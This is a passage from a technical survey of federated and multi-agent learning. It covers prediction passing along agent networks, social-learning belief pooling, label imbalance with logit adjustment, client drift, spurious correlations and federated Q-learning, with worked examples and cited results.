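The results on real data matched the theory less closely. The test treated five American states as agents, with people's travel time to work as the outcome. California had all 37 features and Illinois only 27, with New York, Texas and Florida in between. The task was to predict travel times in Illinois from all 37 features. With up to 800 records per state, Collab did best, beating a local model trained on five times as many records, and imputation did worst. With 2,000 or more records per state, imputation beat Collab, and the local model with five times the data beat both.

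Imputation and Collab should perform equally well in large samples, so the census data must violate some assumption. Features such as sex and marital status are not normally distributed. Commuting probably differs between Illinois and California, which would explain why the local model overtook the others. Once random error is small, differences between populations account for most of the error, as in the threshold rule for averages.

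### Passing predictions along a line

Agents can also help each other when they make predictions. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025) studies agents that see different features of the same cases. The agents form a directed acyclic graph, in which predictions pass along arrows from earlier agents to later ones and never return. Each agent trains once, fitting a linear regression on its own features and the predictions of the agents with arrows to it.

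Agents along a path can together see all the features and still fail to recover what the full evidence would give, as a small example from the paper shows. Let $x_1$ and $y$ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $x_2 = y - x_1$. For instance, $y$ could be a patient's true value, $x_2$ the reading of a faulty analyser, and $x_1$ the amount by which the analyser reads too low. An agent that sees both features can predict $y$ perfectly, because $y = x_1 + x_2$.

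Suppose the first agent sees $x_1$ and the second sees $x_2$. The analyser's fault carries no information about the patient, so the first agent's best prediction is always 0. The second agent receives this constant and has to rely on $x_2$. Its best prediction is $x_2/2$, with the error

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(y - \frac{y - x_1}{2}\right)^2\right] = \frac{1}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(y + x_1)^2\right] = \frac{1}{2}.$$

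The agents can recover $y$ exactly if they act in the opposite order. The agent with the reading sends $x_2/2$, and the agent that knows the fault doubles this number and adds $x_1$. In the original order, a third agent that sees $x_1$ again would also let them recover $y$.

Collab's server could find the perfect model from the original two agents in any order. Their regression coefficients are 0 and 0.5, and the covariance of the features is −1. The equations are then $a - b = 0$ and $b - a/2 = 0.5$, which give $a = b = 1$. The server can use the coefficient of 0 because it knows the covariance, whereas a prediction of 0 for every patient would not help the next agent. Someone still has to see both features of a patient to apply the recovered model.

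### Why a long line works and a hub may not

A longer line gives every feature several chances to become useful. Let $D$ be the number of agents in the line, and suppose that any $M$ consecutive agents see all the features between them. Kearns and colleagues proved that the last agent's error exceeds that of the best linear model on all features by at most the order of

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{D}}.$$

Halving the guaranteed excess therefore takes a line four times as long.

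The proof starts from a property of least squares: the errors that a regression leaves are uncorrelated with each of its inputs. One of those inputs is the previous agent's prediction. An agent could simply copy this prediction, so the error never rises along the line. Because the remaining errors are uncorrelated with the previous prediction, the fall in mean squared error (MSE) from one agent to the next also equals the average squared change in the prediction:

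$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat y_i - \hat y_{i-1})^2\right] = \mathrm{MSE}_{i-1} - \mathrm{MSE}_i$$

An agent that barely improves on its predecessor must therefore make almost the same predictions.

We can divide the line into $D/M$ stretches of $M$ agents each. The error can't fall by more than its initial value in total, so in at least one stretch it falls by no more than a fraction $M/D$ of that value. All the agents in this stretch make nearly the same predictions. Each agent's errors are uncorrelated with its own features, so the last agent's errors must be nearly uncorrelated with the features of every agent in the stretch, which together include all the features. A linear model whose errors are uncorrelated with every feature is the best linear model, so the last agent in the stretch is close to the best, and later agents are at least as good.

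This guarantee covers the worst case and can be very loose. If agents with $x_1$ and $x_2$ alternate in the analyser example, the formula with its constants gives an excess error of at most $16/\sqrt{D}$. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.1 would therefore require 25,600 agents, although three agents are enough to reach zero.

The paper extends the same example to show that some problems need a long line of agents. Take independent variables $z_1, \dots, z_k$, each with variance 1, and let $y = z_k$. The first feature is $x_1 = z_1$, and each later one is $x_i = z_i - z_{i-1}$. The features sum to $y$, but only $x_k$ is correlated with it. The feature $x_{k-1}$ is useful only to an agent that receives a prediction based on $x_k$, then $x_{k-2}$ becomes useful, and so on. Suppose successive agents see $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_k$ in this order, again and again. Each pass brings only one more feature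 into use, so after $p < k$ passes the error is still at least $1/(p+1)$.

Even in the most helpful order, a short line of agents can leave some error. With three features, in the order $x_3, x_2, x_1$, the agents' errors are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5. The second agent passes on $\tfrac{2}{3}x_3 + \tfrac{1}{3}x_2$. To remove the remaining error, the third would need equal amounts of $x_3$ and $x_2$, but it can only scale the mixture, which keeps them in a 2:1 ratio.

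Adding agents in parallel does not make up for a short path. Suppose a hub receives predictions from a thousand agents, each of which sees a single feature. In this problem, every agent without $x_k$ sends 0, so the hub learns only about $x_k$ from the others and has one feature of its own. Its error is at least 1/3, although a model with all the features would have none. More generally, for any $D$ there is a problem with a perfect linear solution such that, in any network where each agent sees one feature and the longest path has $D$ agents, every agent's error is at least $1/(D+1)$. Agents can lengthen the path by exchanging predictions several times and retraining in between, because an agent that takes part twice counts as two agents on the path.

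Features in real data are rarely arranged so unhelpfully. Kearns and colleagues tested lines of 50 agents on two datasets, one with 11 features for predicting wine quality and one with 26 for predicting household appliance energy use. Each agent saw a random 10% to 50% of the features. On the wine data, the agents' error quickly approached that of a linear model with all the features, even when each agent saw only 10%. Results on the appliance data were similar, except that 50 agents were not enough when each saw only 10% of the features.

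They also arranged the 50 agents in trees. When predictions flowed from the root outwards, an agent's error depended on its distance from the root, as the theory suggests. When predictions flowed from the leaves towards the root, an agent's error fell steadily as more agents fed into it. So collecting predictions from many others can work well in practice, although it isn't guaranteed to.

In another version of the experiment, the agents trained small neural networks. Their error sometimes rose along the line, because training a network does not guarantee the best fit, but the lines ended with lower error than the linear model with all the features. The theory also extends to such models, but it compares the line only with models that add up separate contributions from each agent's features.

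That leaves out features that matter only in combination. Suppose two blood types are equally common, and a transfusion succeeds only if donor and recipient match. One agent knows the donor's type and another knows the recipient's. Knowing only one type leaves the chance of success at 50%, so every agent predicts 50%, no matter how many agents are in the line. Even cleverer agents would do no better if they could exchange only their estimates, because both would announce 50% and agree at once. Kearns and colleagues trace this point to the economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, who noted in 1982 that perfectly rational agents can agree on an estimate less accurate than the one they would reach by sharing their observations.

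### Combining beliefs about a stream of observations

Agents that keep observing the same situation have more chances to correct each other. In the field of social learning, each agent updates its beliefs about several hypotheses whenever a new observation arrives. Bordignon, Vlaski and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Heterogeneous Data Based on Social Interactions over Graphs*, describe a standard update with two steps. Let $\mu_k(\theta)$ be agent $k$'s belief in hypothesis $\theta$, and $L_k(\xi_k \mid \theta)$ the probability of its new observation $\xi_k$ if $\theta$ is true. The agent first applies Bayes' rule to its own observation:

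$$\psi_k(\theta) \propto \mu_k(\theta)\, L_k(\xi_k \mid \theta)$$

It then averages the logarithms of its own and its neighbours' results, with weights $a_{\ell k}$ that add up to 1:

$$\log \mu_k(\theta) = \sum_{\ell} a_{\ell k} \log \psi_\ell(\theta) + \text{constant}$$

The constant makes the beliefs add up to 1. The observations themselves stay private.

Agents can learn the truth together even if none could learn it alone. The usual requirement, called global identifiability, is that for every false hypothesis, at least one agent's observations have different probabilities under that hypothesis than under the truth. If the agents also know these probabilities, initially rule out no hypothesis, and share a network that eventually carries information from each agent to every other, then every agent's belief in the truth approaches 1.

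Suppose there are three hypotheses, A, B and C, and B is true. Agent 1's observations are four times as likely under A or B as under C, so they rule out C but can't distinguish A from B. Agent 2's observations rule out A but can't distinguish B from C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Product | 4 | 16 | 4 |

If the observations are independent and the agents start with equal beliefs, multiplying is the correct way to combine them, and B gets a probability of 67%. The update above averages the logarithms instead, which with equal weights gives 2 : 4 : 2, or 50% for B. Averaging would be exactly right if both agents had seen the same observation, but it understates the evidence when they have seen different ones. It keeps agents from becoming overconfident by counting the same evidence twice, and it only slows their learning. If every round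 brings the same ratios, the odds of B against each alternative double each time, and after ten rounds both agents give B a probability of 99.8%.

### One miscalibrated agent

The result changes if agent 2 is miscalibrated and treats its observations as 20 times as likely under C as under A, instead of four times.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent 2, miscalibrated | 1 | 4 | 20 |
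| Product | 4 | 16 | 20 |

C now leads, and both agents end up believing it. Agent 1 would have rejected C on its own, so pooling caused its error. More observations make this worse. With equal weights, the odds of C against B are about 3 to 1 after ten rounds and 260 to 1 after fifty.

Bordignon and colleagues give a condition for two hypotheses that also covers agents with wrong probabilities. Applied to B and C, with B true, it requires

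$$\sum_k \pi_k\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{L_k(\xi_k \mid B)}{L_k(\xi_k \mid C)}\right] > 0.$$

Here $L_k$ is the probability that agent $k$ uses, whether or not it is correct, and $\pi_k$ is the agent's influence, which follows from the weights in the network. Agent 1 contributes $\log 4 = 1.39$ in favour of B, and agent 2 contributes $\log 5 = 1.61$ in favour of C. C wins if the agents have equal influence, but B would win if agent 1 had more than 54% of the influence.

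B would also win if a second agent like agent 1 joined with the same influence as the others. The product would then be 16 : 64 : 20, and even the miscalibrated agent, which would settle on C on its own, would learn the truth. The same procedure can correct the faulty agent or mislead the sound ones, depending on which side has more evidence. When agents pool beliefs about a fixed set of hypotheses, a small surplus of false evidence in every round eventually makes them nearly certain of a false hypothesis, whereas the ten hospitals' average with one faulty analyser settles on a compromise.

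### Agents that see a patch of an image

In practice, agents rarely know the correct probabilities and have to learn them from data. Bordignon and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten zeros and ones. They cut each image into nine patches and gave each patch to a different agent. Agents 1 and 9 saw almost nothing of the digit. Each agent independently trained a small neural network on its patch of 200 labelled images. The agents then watched a stream of unlabelled images and exchanged beliefs with their neighbours.

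The digit in the stream changed every 1,000 images. Under the standard update, agents that had become certain of one digit would be very slow to switch to the next, so the experiment used a version that gradually discounts old evidence. Agent 1 identified the digit correctly except for a short time after each change, even though its patch was nearly empty.

The researchers compared the network with AdaBoost, an established method that trains classifiers one after another and combines their votes centrally. AdaBoost made mistakes throughout the stream. In a harder test, with 40 training images per agent, AdaBoost was more accurate on the first image, but the network had overtaken it by about the fourth. This comparison favours the network, because AdaBoost judged each image separately while the agents could use the fact that successive images showed the same digit. The experiment is better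 evidence that a nearly blind agent can rely on its neighbours than that exchanging beliefs is a better way to classify images.

An agent that sees almost nothing is also less harmful than a miscalibrated one. If its classifier merely guesses, it adds no evidence for either answer and only slows the others down. The theory allows all agents but one to guess, as long as the remaining one does better than chance and has enough training data. To correct for agents that lean towards one answer, each agent first subtracts its classifier's average output on its own training set, which has equally many examples of each digit, from the classifier's output. The agents then combine the results. If agent 2 in the example exaggerates C by a factor of five whatever it sees, this step would remove the error. It wouldn't help if the exaggeration began after training, for instance because of a drifting sensor.

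### Agents that know only some of the answers

An agent may see the whole image without having learned all the possible answers. In *Classification with a Network of Partially Informative Agents*, Yao and Sundaram (2024) used photographs from ten classes, such as cats, dogs and aeroplanes, and trained each of nine agents on only four classes. An ordinary classifier would divide all its probability among the four classes it was trained on, even when the picture shows something else.

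To avoid this, Yao and Sundaram have each agent give every unfamiliar class the same belief as its most likely familiar class. An agent can then reject only classes it has learned. To combine beliefs, an agent takes the lowest value for each class among its own and its neighbours' beliefs, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The network works by elimination, so once one agent has good grounds to reject dogs, the others reject dogs too.

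The agents used weak classifiers. A similar but larger classifier, trained centrally on all ten classes, was right only 47% of the time and did worst on cats. When all nine agents received a series of different cat pictures, every agent ranked cats first after about ten pictures. Agents that had never learned cats also contributed. One of them had learned aeroplanes, and it helped the network reject aeroplanes quickly because the cat pictures looked more like the other classes it had learned.

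The researchers then gave a much better classifier to one agent at a time. This sped up the whole network when that agent could tell cats from dogs, the most confusing pair, but otherwise did little for the other agents. A better model therefore helps such a network most when it can distinguish classes that the other agents find hard to tell apart.

Under elimination, unlike averaging, if one agent wrongly assigns the true class a very low belief, its neighbours adopt that value no matter how many others disagree. The proof that every agent finds the truth rules this out by assuming that each agent can, on average, correctly distinguish between the classes it has learned.

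### When agents share only part of a belief

Agents with accurate probabilities can still mislead each other if their messages leave too much out. *Social Learning with Partial Information Sharing* (Bordignon, Matta and Sayed, 2020) considers weather stations used only to determine whether it is sunny. To save communication, each station sends only its belief in "sunny". The receiver divides the remaining probability equally among the other hypotheses, such as cloudy, rainy and snowing, and averages the logarithms as before.

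If it is sunny, all the stations find this out under mild assumptions. If it isn't, the outcome depends on how similar the hypotheses are. Suppose it is cloudy and the stations record whether the air is dry, which happens in 70% of sunny hours, 60% of cloudy hours, 20% of rainy hours and 10% of snowy hours. Stations that shared their full beliefs would eventually settle on "cloudy", because they can tell 60% from 70% with enough readings.

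Stations that share only their belief in "sunny" are in effect comparing two hypotheses, "sunny" and "not sunny". Since they treat the three alternatives to "sunny" as equally likely, they expect dry air in $(60 + 20 + 10)/3 = 30\%$ of hours if it isn't sunny. The observed 60% is much closer to the 70% they expect if it is sunny. As readings accumulate, every station therefore becomes certain of the false conclusion that it is sunny.

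Bordignon and colleagues measure how close a hypothesis is to the truth by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio between the two. They average this divergence over the network, weighting each agent by its influence. The whole network comes to believe the shared false hypothesis when this average is smaller for that hypothesis than for the equal mixture of all the others. Here the average is 0.02 for the false hypothesis and 0.19 for the mixture.

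The stations would not make this mistake if they tested for snow. Dry air in 60% of hours is much closer to the 50% expected from an equal mixture of the other three weather types than to the 10% expected from snow. They would correctly reject snow, but under this rule they would then treat sunny, cloudy and rainy weather as equally likely.

A station can also keep its own full belief and use the simplified version only for its neighbours. This retains more of its knowledge, but the network can still settle on a false hypothesis if the stations give their own beliefs too little weight.

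## What does pooling do when labels are unbalanced?

An agent that sees every feature of its cases can still learn too little about a class (the cases that share a label) if it has few examples of that class. Suppose two hospitals have the same number of patients, but 1% are ill at one and 50% are ill at the other. The hospitals are otherwise alike, so ill patients have the same chance of any given test result at both, and healthy patients also have the same chance at both. One result is ten times as likely in an ill patient as in a healthy one.

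At the first hospital, the odds of disease are 1 to 99 before the test and 10 to 99 after it, a probability of 9%. At the second, they are 1 to 1 before the test and 10 to 1 after it, a probability of 91%. A model that picks the more likely label will label this patient healthy at the first hospital and ill at the second. The first hospital's model predicts disease only for results that are more than 99 times as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones. This minimises its total mistakes, but it may miss almost everyone who is ill.

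*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses the balanced error, which is the average of each class's error rate. A model that calls everyone at the first hospital healthy has an ordinary error of 1% and a balanced error of 50%.

Training produces this tendency through the scores, or logits, that a classifier computes for each class. Each training example raises the score of its own class and lowers the others, so a rare class's score is mostly pushed down. If the agent has no examples of a class, nothing raises that class's score. *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022) followed five agents that classified small photographs from the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10. All started from the same shared model. After more local training, they were more accurate on their common classes, much less accurate on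 their rare ones, and almost always wrong on classes they lacked.

### Rare for one agent or rare everywhere

If a class is rare for one agent but common overall, pooling the data removes the tendency to underpredict it. In the two hospitals' combined records, 25.5% of patients are ill, and the test result above implies a 77% chance of disease. A centralized model would therefore predict that the patient is ill, although 77% is far too high for a patient at the first hospital.

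If ten hospitals all have a disease rate of 1%, their pooled records also have a rate of 1%. Pooling gives the model ten times as many ill patients to learn from, which reduces its random error. But the odds of disease before the test remain 1 to 99, and the model still classifies the patient as healthy.

*FedLTLib* (Lin and Wang, 2026), a benchmark for unbalanced federated data, uses a separate number for each of the two kinds of imbalance. The imbalance factor is the size of the largest class in the combined data divided by the size of the smallest. The other number, $\alpha$, controls how evenly each class is spread across the agents, and a small $\alpha$ leaves many agents without some classes.

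Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Are Your Own Best Teacher*, found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls both when labels are unevenly spread across agents and when they are unbalanced overall. With balanced classes overall but very uneven agents ($\alpha = 0.1$), a centralized model classified 90.0% of test images correctly and federated averaging 72.5%. Because the combined data were balanced, the loss came from training in separate places. With an imbalance factor of 100 and more even agents ($\alpha = 0.5$), accuracy was 68.2% for the centralized model and 58.2% for federated averaging. Some of the centralized model's decline must reflect its smaller training set, since researchers create the imbalance by discarding images. But correcting for label frequencies raised its accuracy to 77.3%, so the imbalance also caused some of the decline.

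### Averaging parameters is not pooling data

The simplest model of the two hospitals ignores all features and has one parameter, an intercept $w$ equal to the log-odds of disease. Its best value is $\ln(0.01/0.99) \approx -4.6$ for the first hospital and 0 for the second. If each hospital trains to the end and a server averages the results once, the shared intercept is −2.3, which implies a disease rate of

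$$\frac{1}{1+e^{2.3}} \approx 9\%.$$

The combined records would give 25.5%. The averages differ because log-odds stretch the scale near zero. A fall from 50% to 9% changes the intercept by as much as a fall from 1% to 0.1%. The gap between the averages is heterogeneity bias relative to the common goal.

Averaging after every step avoids the problem, as it did for the two agents with a single parameter in the first section. Let $\sigma(w) = 1/(1+e^{-w})$ be the rate that the intercept implies. At a hospital with disease rate $r_k$, the gradient of the loss is $\sigma(w) - r_k$. If both hospitals take one step of length $\eta$ from the same $w$, the average of their results is

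$$w - \eta\left(\sigma(w) - \frac{0.01 + 0.5}{2}\right),$$

which stops changing when $\sigma(w) = 0.255$. This works because both hospitals compute their gradients at the same $w$. From the second local step on, they no longer do. With $\eta = 1$, the shared model settles at 22% if the hospitals take 10 local steps between averagings and at 11% if they take 100. With still more steps, it approaches the 9% of one-shot averaging.

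The literature calls this movement towards each agent's own optimum client drift. A bound in *Who Trains Matters* (2026) separates its causes. For sufficiently short steps, the squared distance that an agent moves in $k$ local steps is at most

$$16\eta^2\left(k^2 G^2 + k s^2\right),$$

where $G$ is the typical size of the agent's gradient at the shared model and $s^2$ is the variance of the noise from small batches. The noise partly cancels from step to step, so its term grows in proportion to $k$. The agent's own gradient keeps pulling in much the same direction, and its term grows with $k^2$.

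### Taking the label frequencies out of the model

Logit adjustment corrects the scores for how common each label was in training. Let $f_y(x)$ be the model's score for label $y$ and $\pi_y$ that label's share of the training data. One version leaves training alone and then predicts the label with the highest value of

$$f_y(x) - \tau \log \pi_y.$$

The factor $\tau$ is 1 if the model's probabilities are accurate; otherwise it has to be tuned. For the patient at the first hospital, the log-odds of disease are −2.3. Subtracting the −4.6 due to the hospital's low disease rate leaves +2.3, so the prediction changes to "ill".

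The other version of the method puts the frequencies into the training loss:

$$\ell(y, f(x)) = -\log \frac{e^{f_y(x) + \tau \log \pi_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f_{y'}(x) + \tau \log \pi_{y'}}}$$

The added terms already account for how common each label is, so $f$ only has to learn how well each label explains the features. At prediction time, the agent uses $f$ without the added terms. Menon and colleagues explain that a more obvious remedy, multiplying the loss on rare cases by a large weight, can achieve little because a flexible model can fit every training example, and its loss is then close to zero whatever the weights.

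In federated learning, each agent can adjust its loss using its own label frequencies. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) proved in *CalFAT* that with the ordinary loss, agents with different label frequencies arrive at different parameters however much data they have. With $\tau = 1$ in the adjusted loss, their parameters converge to the same values. In the hospital example, the added terms contribute −4.6 at one hospital and 0 at the other, and both hospitals fit a remaining intercept of 0, so averaging their intercepts does no harm after any number of local steps.

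The proof assumes that a class looks the same at every agent. This assumption fails for the iron-deficient patients in the first section, because the Amsterdam hospital saw mostly severe cases, while the cases among blood donors were mostly mild. Even where the assumption holds, *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) warns that a few training examples may represent a rare class poorly.

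Missing classes cause another difficulty, because the logarithm of a zero frequency is undefined. Chen, Liu and colleagues add a small constant to every frequency. This keeps the formula usable but provides no information about what the missing class looks like. Yan and colleagues instead mix the agent's estimated frequencies $\pi_k$ with the federation's, $\pi_g$:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}} = (1-\gamma)\,\pi_g + \gamma\,\pi_k$$

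In their tests, mixing the two sets of frequencies worked better than using either alone. One reason may be that the mixture keeps a realistic frequency for a class the agent lacks.

### Restoring each agent's base rate

A shared model without label frequencies treats illness and health as equally likely before the test. It therefore gives every patient with the test result above a 91% chance of disease, which is correct only at the second hospital. Agent $k$ can restore its own base rate at prediction time:

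$$P_k(y \mid x) \propto P(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_k(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the frequencies built into the shared model, in this case 50% for each label. At the first hospital, the odds of 10 to 1 become 10 to 99, or 9% again. Both hospitals get the right probability from one shared model by supplying only their own disease rate.

Restoring the first hospital's base rate makes its model classify the patient as healthy again. This is a reason to separate the probability from the decision. A doctor who considers a missed case much worse than a false alarm can order further tests even when the probability of disease is 9%.

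The swap requires calibrated probabilities, as *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) emphasises, and drift can make them miscalibrated. If the server averages the two intercepts once and then assumes that the result reflects the combined rate of 25.5%, the formula will produce base rates of 0.3% and 23% instead of 1% and 50%. *FedCal* (2024) argues more generally that when labels are skewed, drift sets a lower limit on the shared model's calibration error.

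Another approach is to adjust the label frequencies during training. *Overcoming label shift with target-aware federated learning* (2024) weights the agents so that their combined label mix matches that of a target population. For a third hospital with a disease rate of 10%, the weights would be about 82% for the hospital with a 1% rate and 18% for the one with a 50% rate. The match is exact if the agents average after every step, but not if they take several local steps between averages. No weights can match a hospital with a rate of 60%, because a mixture of 1% and 50% cannot exceed 50%.

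### Aligning what the agents' models compute

Label imbalance also affects a network's representations, the lists of numbers that it computes from an image before scoring the labels. If agents train on different classes, their networks may represent the same kind of image differently. Mukhtiar, Mahmood and Sheng (2026), in *CoRe-Fed*, try to reduce this in several steps. Each agent scales its images' representations to length 1 and sends their mean, $z_i$, to the server. The server averages these means into a common vector $z_g$ and moves each agent's vector towards it:

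$$\tilde z_i = z_i + \beta\left(\cos(z_i, z_g)\, z_g - z_i\right)$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and $\beta$ sets how far to move. The server then averages the agents' updates, giving more weight to agents whose adjusted vectors align well with $z_g$ and to agents that have seldom taken part.

On CIFAR-10 with 100 agents and $\alpha = 0.5$, this method classified 72.2% of test images correctly, compared with 68.1% for the best of five alternatives. The paper gives no results for individual classes, which would be useful because the method uses a single mean per agent. Suppose two agents agree perfectly, both representing cats as (1, 0) and dogs as (0, 1). If one has 90% cats and the other 90% dogs, their means are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and each has a cosine of only 0.78 with the common vector. The method would correct for a disagreement that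 doesn't exist. In a federation with mostly cats, it would also give less weight to the agent with most of the dogs.

### Results for the rare classes

An overall score can hide how a correction affects rare classes. Yan and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with an imbalance factor of 100 and $\alpha = 0.5$. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for classes with more than 100 training images (common), 20 to 100 (medium) and fewer than 20 (rare).

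| Training method | Common | Medium | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 56.9 | 31.9 | 7.5 | 33.3 |
| Logit adjustment | 51.5 | 34.4 | 21.1 | 36.4 |
| Altered images and self-distillation | 65.3 | 42.7 | 13.9 | 42.0 |
| Altered images and logit adjustment | 56.0 | 42.5 | 27.3 | 41.7 |
| All three | 60.3 | 47.0 | 28.6 | 46.1 |

In self-distillation, the model's prediction for a slightly altered image is the target for a heavily altered copy. The methods in the third and fourth rows have almost the same overall accuracy, but the fourth is about twice as accurate on rare classes. Logit adjustment alone nearly triples rare-class accuracy but lowers accuracy on common classes by 5 points.

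Lin and Wang ran the full method in their own benchmark and found a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10 with an imbalance factor of 100, federated averaging scored 85.2% on common classes, 58.5% on medium and 34.7% on rare. The full method scored 82.0%, 78.8% and 75.0%. The 2022 method from *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration*, which adjusts scores using only the agent's own class counts, reached just 39.9% on rare classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, FedIC had the lowest overall accuracy of nine methods but the highest accuracy on rare classes. But the benchmark's overall scores are inconsistent with its results by group, so small differences between methods mean little.

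Corrections can't make up for missing examples. On ImageNet-LT, where the rarest class has five training images, the full method was the best of 15, but it only raised accuracy on rare classes from 7.4% to 15.4%.

### When agents learn different shortcuts

Even with balanced labels, agents can learn a misleading link between a label and an irrelevant feature. *Bias-Eliminating Augmentation Learning for Debiased Federated Learning* (Xu, Lin and Wang, 2023) gives the example of pet owners who train a classifier on their own photographs. An owner with an orange cat and a black dog may end up with a model that recognises colours instead of animals. The correlation between colour and animal is spurious, since another owner may have a black cat and an orange dog.

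Their method, FedBEAL, creates training images that break the link. An agent takes two images with different labels, $x_i$ and $x_j$, and a small network produces a mask $M$ that combines them pixel by pixel:

$$\tilde x = M \odot x_i + (1-M) \odot x_j$$

The new image keeps the label of $x_i$. The agent trains the mask network so that the shared model reacts to $\tilde x$ as it does to $x_i$, while the agent's own model from the previous round reacts to it as it does to $x_j$. The agent's own model relies more on colour than the shared model does, so the result should be an image with the animal from $x_i$ and the colour from $x_j$. The agent then trains on these images and its original ones, and the server averages the models as usual.

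In one test, ten agents learned to recognise coloured digits, and 99.9% of each agent's training images followed its own link between colour and digit. On test images without these links, standalone models were right 14.5% of the time, federated averaging 72.7% and FedBEAL 92.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from averaging alone, because the agents had learned conflicting shortcuts. MixStyle, an existing technique that transfers style between images, scored higher still, at 99.2%. But on another test, where the misleading feature was part of a collage, it scored only 34.1%, compared with 64.5% for FedBEAL. FedBEAL's advantage is that nobody has to know the type of shortcut in advance.

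Averaging does not help with a shortcut that all agents share. *Every Client Is an Environment* (2026) tested this in simulated forecasting by giving agent $k$ a spurious correlation of strength $\bar c + \delta r_k$, where $r_k$ was +1 for half the agents and −1 for the others. A larger $\delta$ made standalone models rely more on the spurious feature. The error that remained after pooling depended on the common part, $\bar c$, as with the fault that all ten analysers shared. FedBEAL has the same limit because it needs a shared model that is less biased than the agent's own, and if every owner has an orange cat, both models will rely on colour.

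Later methods are meant to make the shared model itself more robust. *Reducing Spurious Correlation for Federated Domain Generalization* (2024) alters features during local training and adjusts the agents' weights to help the model predict well in settings no agent has seen. *FedDiverse* (2025) instead selects which agents train together, so that one shared model can work for all of them despite their different spurious correlations.

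## Can agents that explore different places fill each other's gaps?

In reinforcement learning, an agent's behaviour determines which data it gets. The doctor's program learns nothing about the high dose if it never tries it. Pooling could supply the missing estimate if another program has given that dose to similar patients.

Suppose the agents act in separate copies of one environment. Taking a given action in a given state then has the same average reward and the same chance of leading to each next state for every agent. The agents differ only in how they behave, and therefore in their coverage.

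### Averaging Q-tables

In federated Q-learning, each agent $k$ keeps its own table $Q_k$ with one entry for every pair of state and action. Each local step is an ordinary Q-learning update, which moves the entry for the pair just visited a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards its new target. After a fixed number of local steps, the agents send their tables to a server, which combines them entry by entry:

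$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(s,a)\, Q_k(s,a)$$

The weights for each entry add up to 1. The simplest choice is equal averaging, where every weight is $1/K$. Every agent replaces its table with the shared one and continues learning from it.

Equal averaging is slow when only a few agents visit a state-action pair. Suppose an action ends the task with a reward of 10, so its correct Q-value is 10, and the shared estimate starts at 0. Agent 1 tries this action often enough in every round to learn its value, and agent 2 never tries it. In the first round, the server averages 10 and 0 to get 5. Agent 1 then relearns the 10 while agent 2 keeps the 5, so the second average is 7.5, and the third is 8.75. If the server weighted each agent's estimate by its number of visits, agent 2's estimate would have no weight and the shared estimate would be 10 after one round.

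When only one of $K$ agents visits the pair, equal averaging closes $1/K$ of the remaining gap each round. With 20 agents, the shared estimate is 4.0 after ten rounds and comes within 1 of the correct value only after 45. More visits per round wouldn't help, because the other 19 agents would still contribute the old value to the average. Those 19 agents do gain an estimate they would never have found alone. But the visiting agent has the correct value after one round, and each averaging replaces it with a worse one.

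Woo, Joshi and Chi (2025), in *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning*, propose weights that depend on visits, which they call importance averaging:

$$w_k(s,a) \propto (1-\alpha)^{-n_k(s,a)}$$

Here $n_k(s,a)$ is the number of times agent $k$ has visited the pair since the last averaging. Each visit multiplies the old value's share of the agent's entry by $1-\alpha$, and agents whose entries depend less on the old value get more weight. An agent with no visits still gets a small weight. In the example with two agents and $\alpha = 0.1$, 50 visits give agent 1 a weight 194 times that of agent 2, and the shared estimate reaches 9.9 in the first round. With only 20 visits, the ratio is 8 and the estimate reaches 7.8.

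### How many samples the agents need

Earlier analyses of federated Q-learning required every agent to visit every pair. Woo and colleagues proved that the agents only have to cover all the pairs together. Let $\mu_k(s,a)$ be the share of its steps that agent $k$ spends at a pair in the long run, and let $\bar\mu(s,a)$ be the average of these shares over the agents. Two numbers then describe the federation:

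$$\mu_{\text{avg}} = \min_{s,a}\, \bar\mu(s,a), \qquad C_{\text{het}} = \max_{k,s,a} \frac{\mu_k(s,a)}{\bar\mu(s,a)}$$

The first is the agents' average share of steps at the pair they visit least. The second measures how unevenly visits are divided among the agents. It is 1 if all agents behave alike, and it reaches $K$ if a single agent makes all the visits to some pair.

Suppose we want every entry of the shared table to be within $\varepsilon$ of the correct value. Apart from constants, logarithmic factors and a start-up cost, the number of samples that suffices for each agent is

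$$\frac{C_{\text{het}}}{K \mu_{\text{avg}} (1-\gamma)^5 \varepsilon^2} \quad \text{with equal averaging,} \qquad \frac{1}{K \mu_{\text{avg}} (1-\gamma)^5 \varepsilon^2} \quad \text{with importance averaging.}$$

As before, $K$ is the number of agents and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The formulas show how the sample requirement grows, but they aren't useful for estimating actual sample sizes, since the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^5$ alone is 100,000 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

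Importance averaging gives a linear speedup: the number of samples each agent needs falls in proportion to the number of agents, $K$. With equal averaging, $C_{\text{het}}$ can cancel this speedup. *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning* includes an experiment with 20 agents, each of which always takes the same action, different from every other agent's. Here $C_{\text{het}} = 20 = K$, so the bound for equal averaging does not guarantee any speedup. Importance averaging converged faster than equal averaging in this test.

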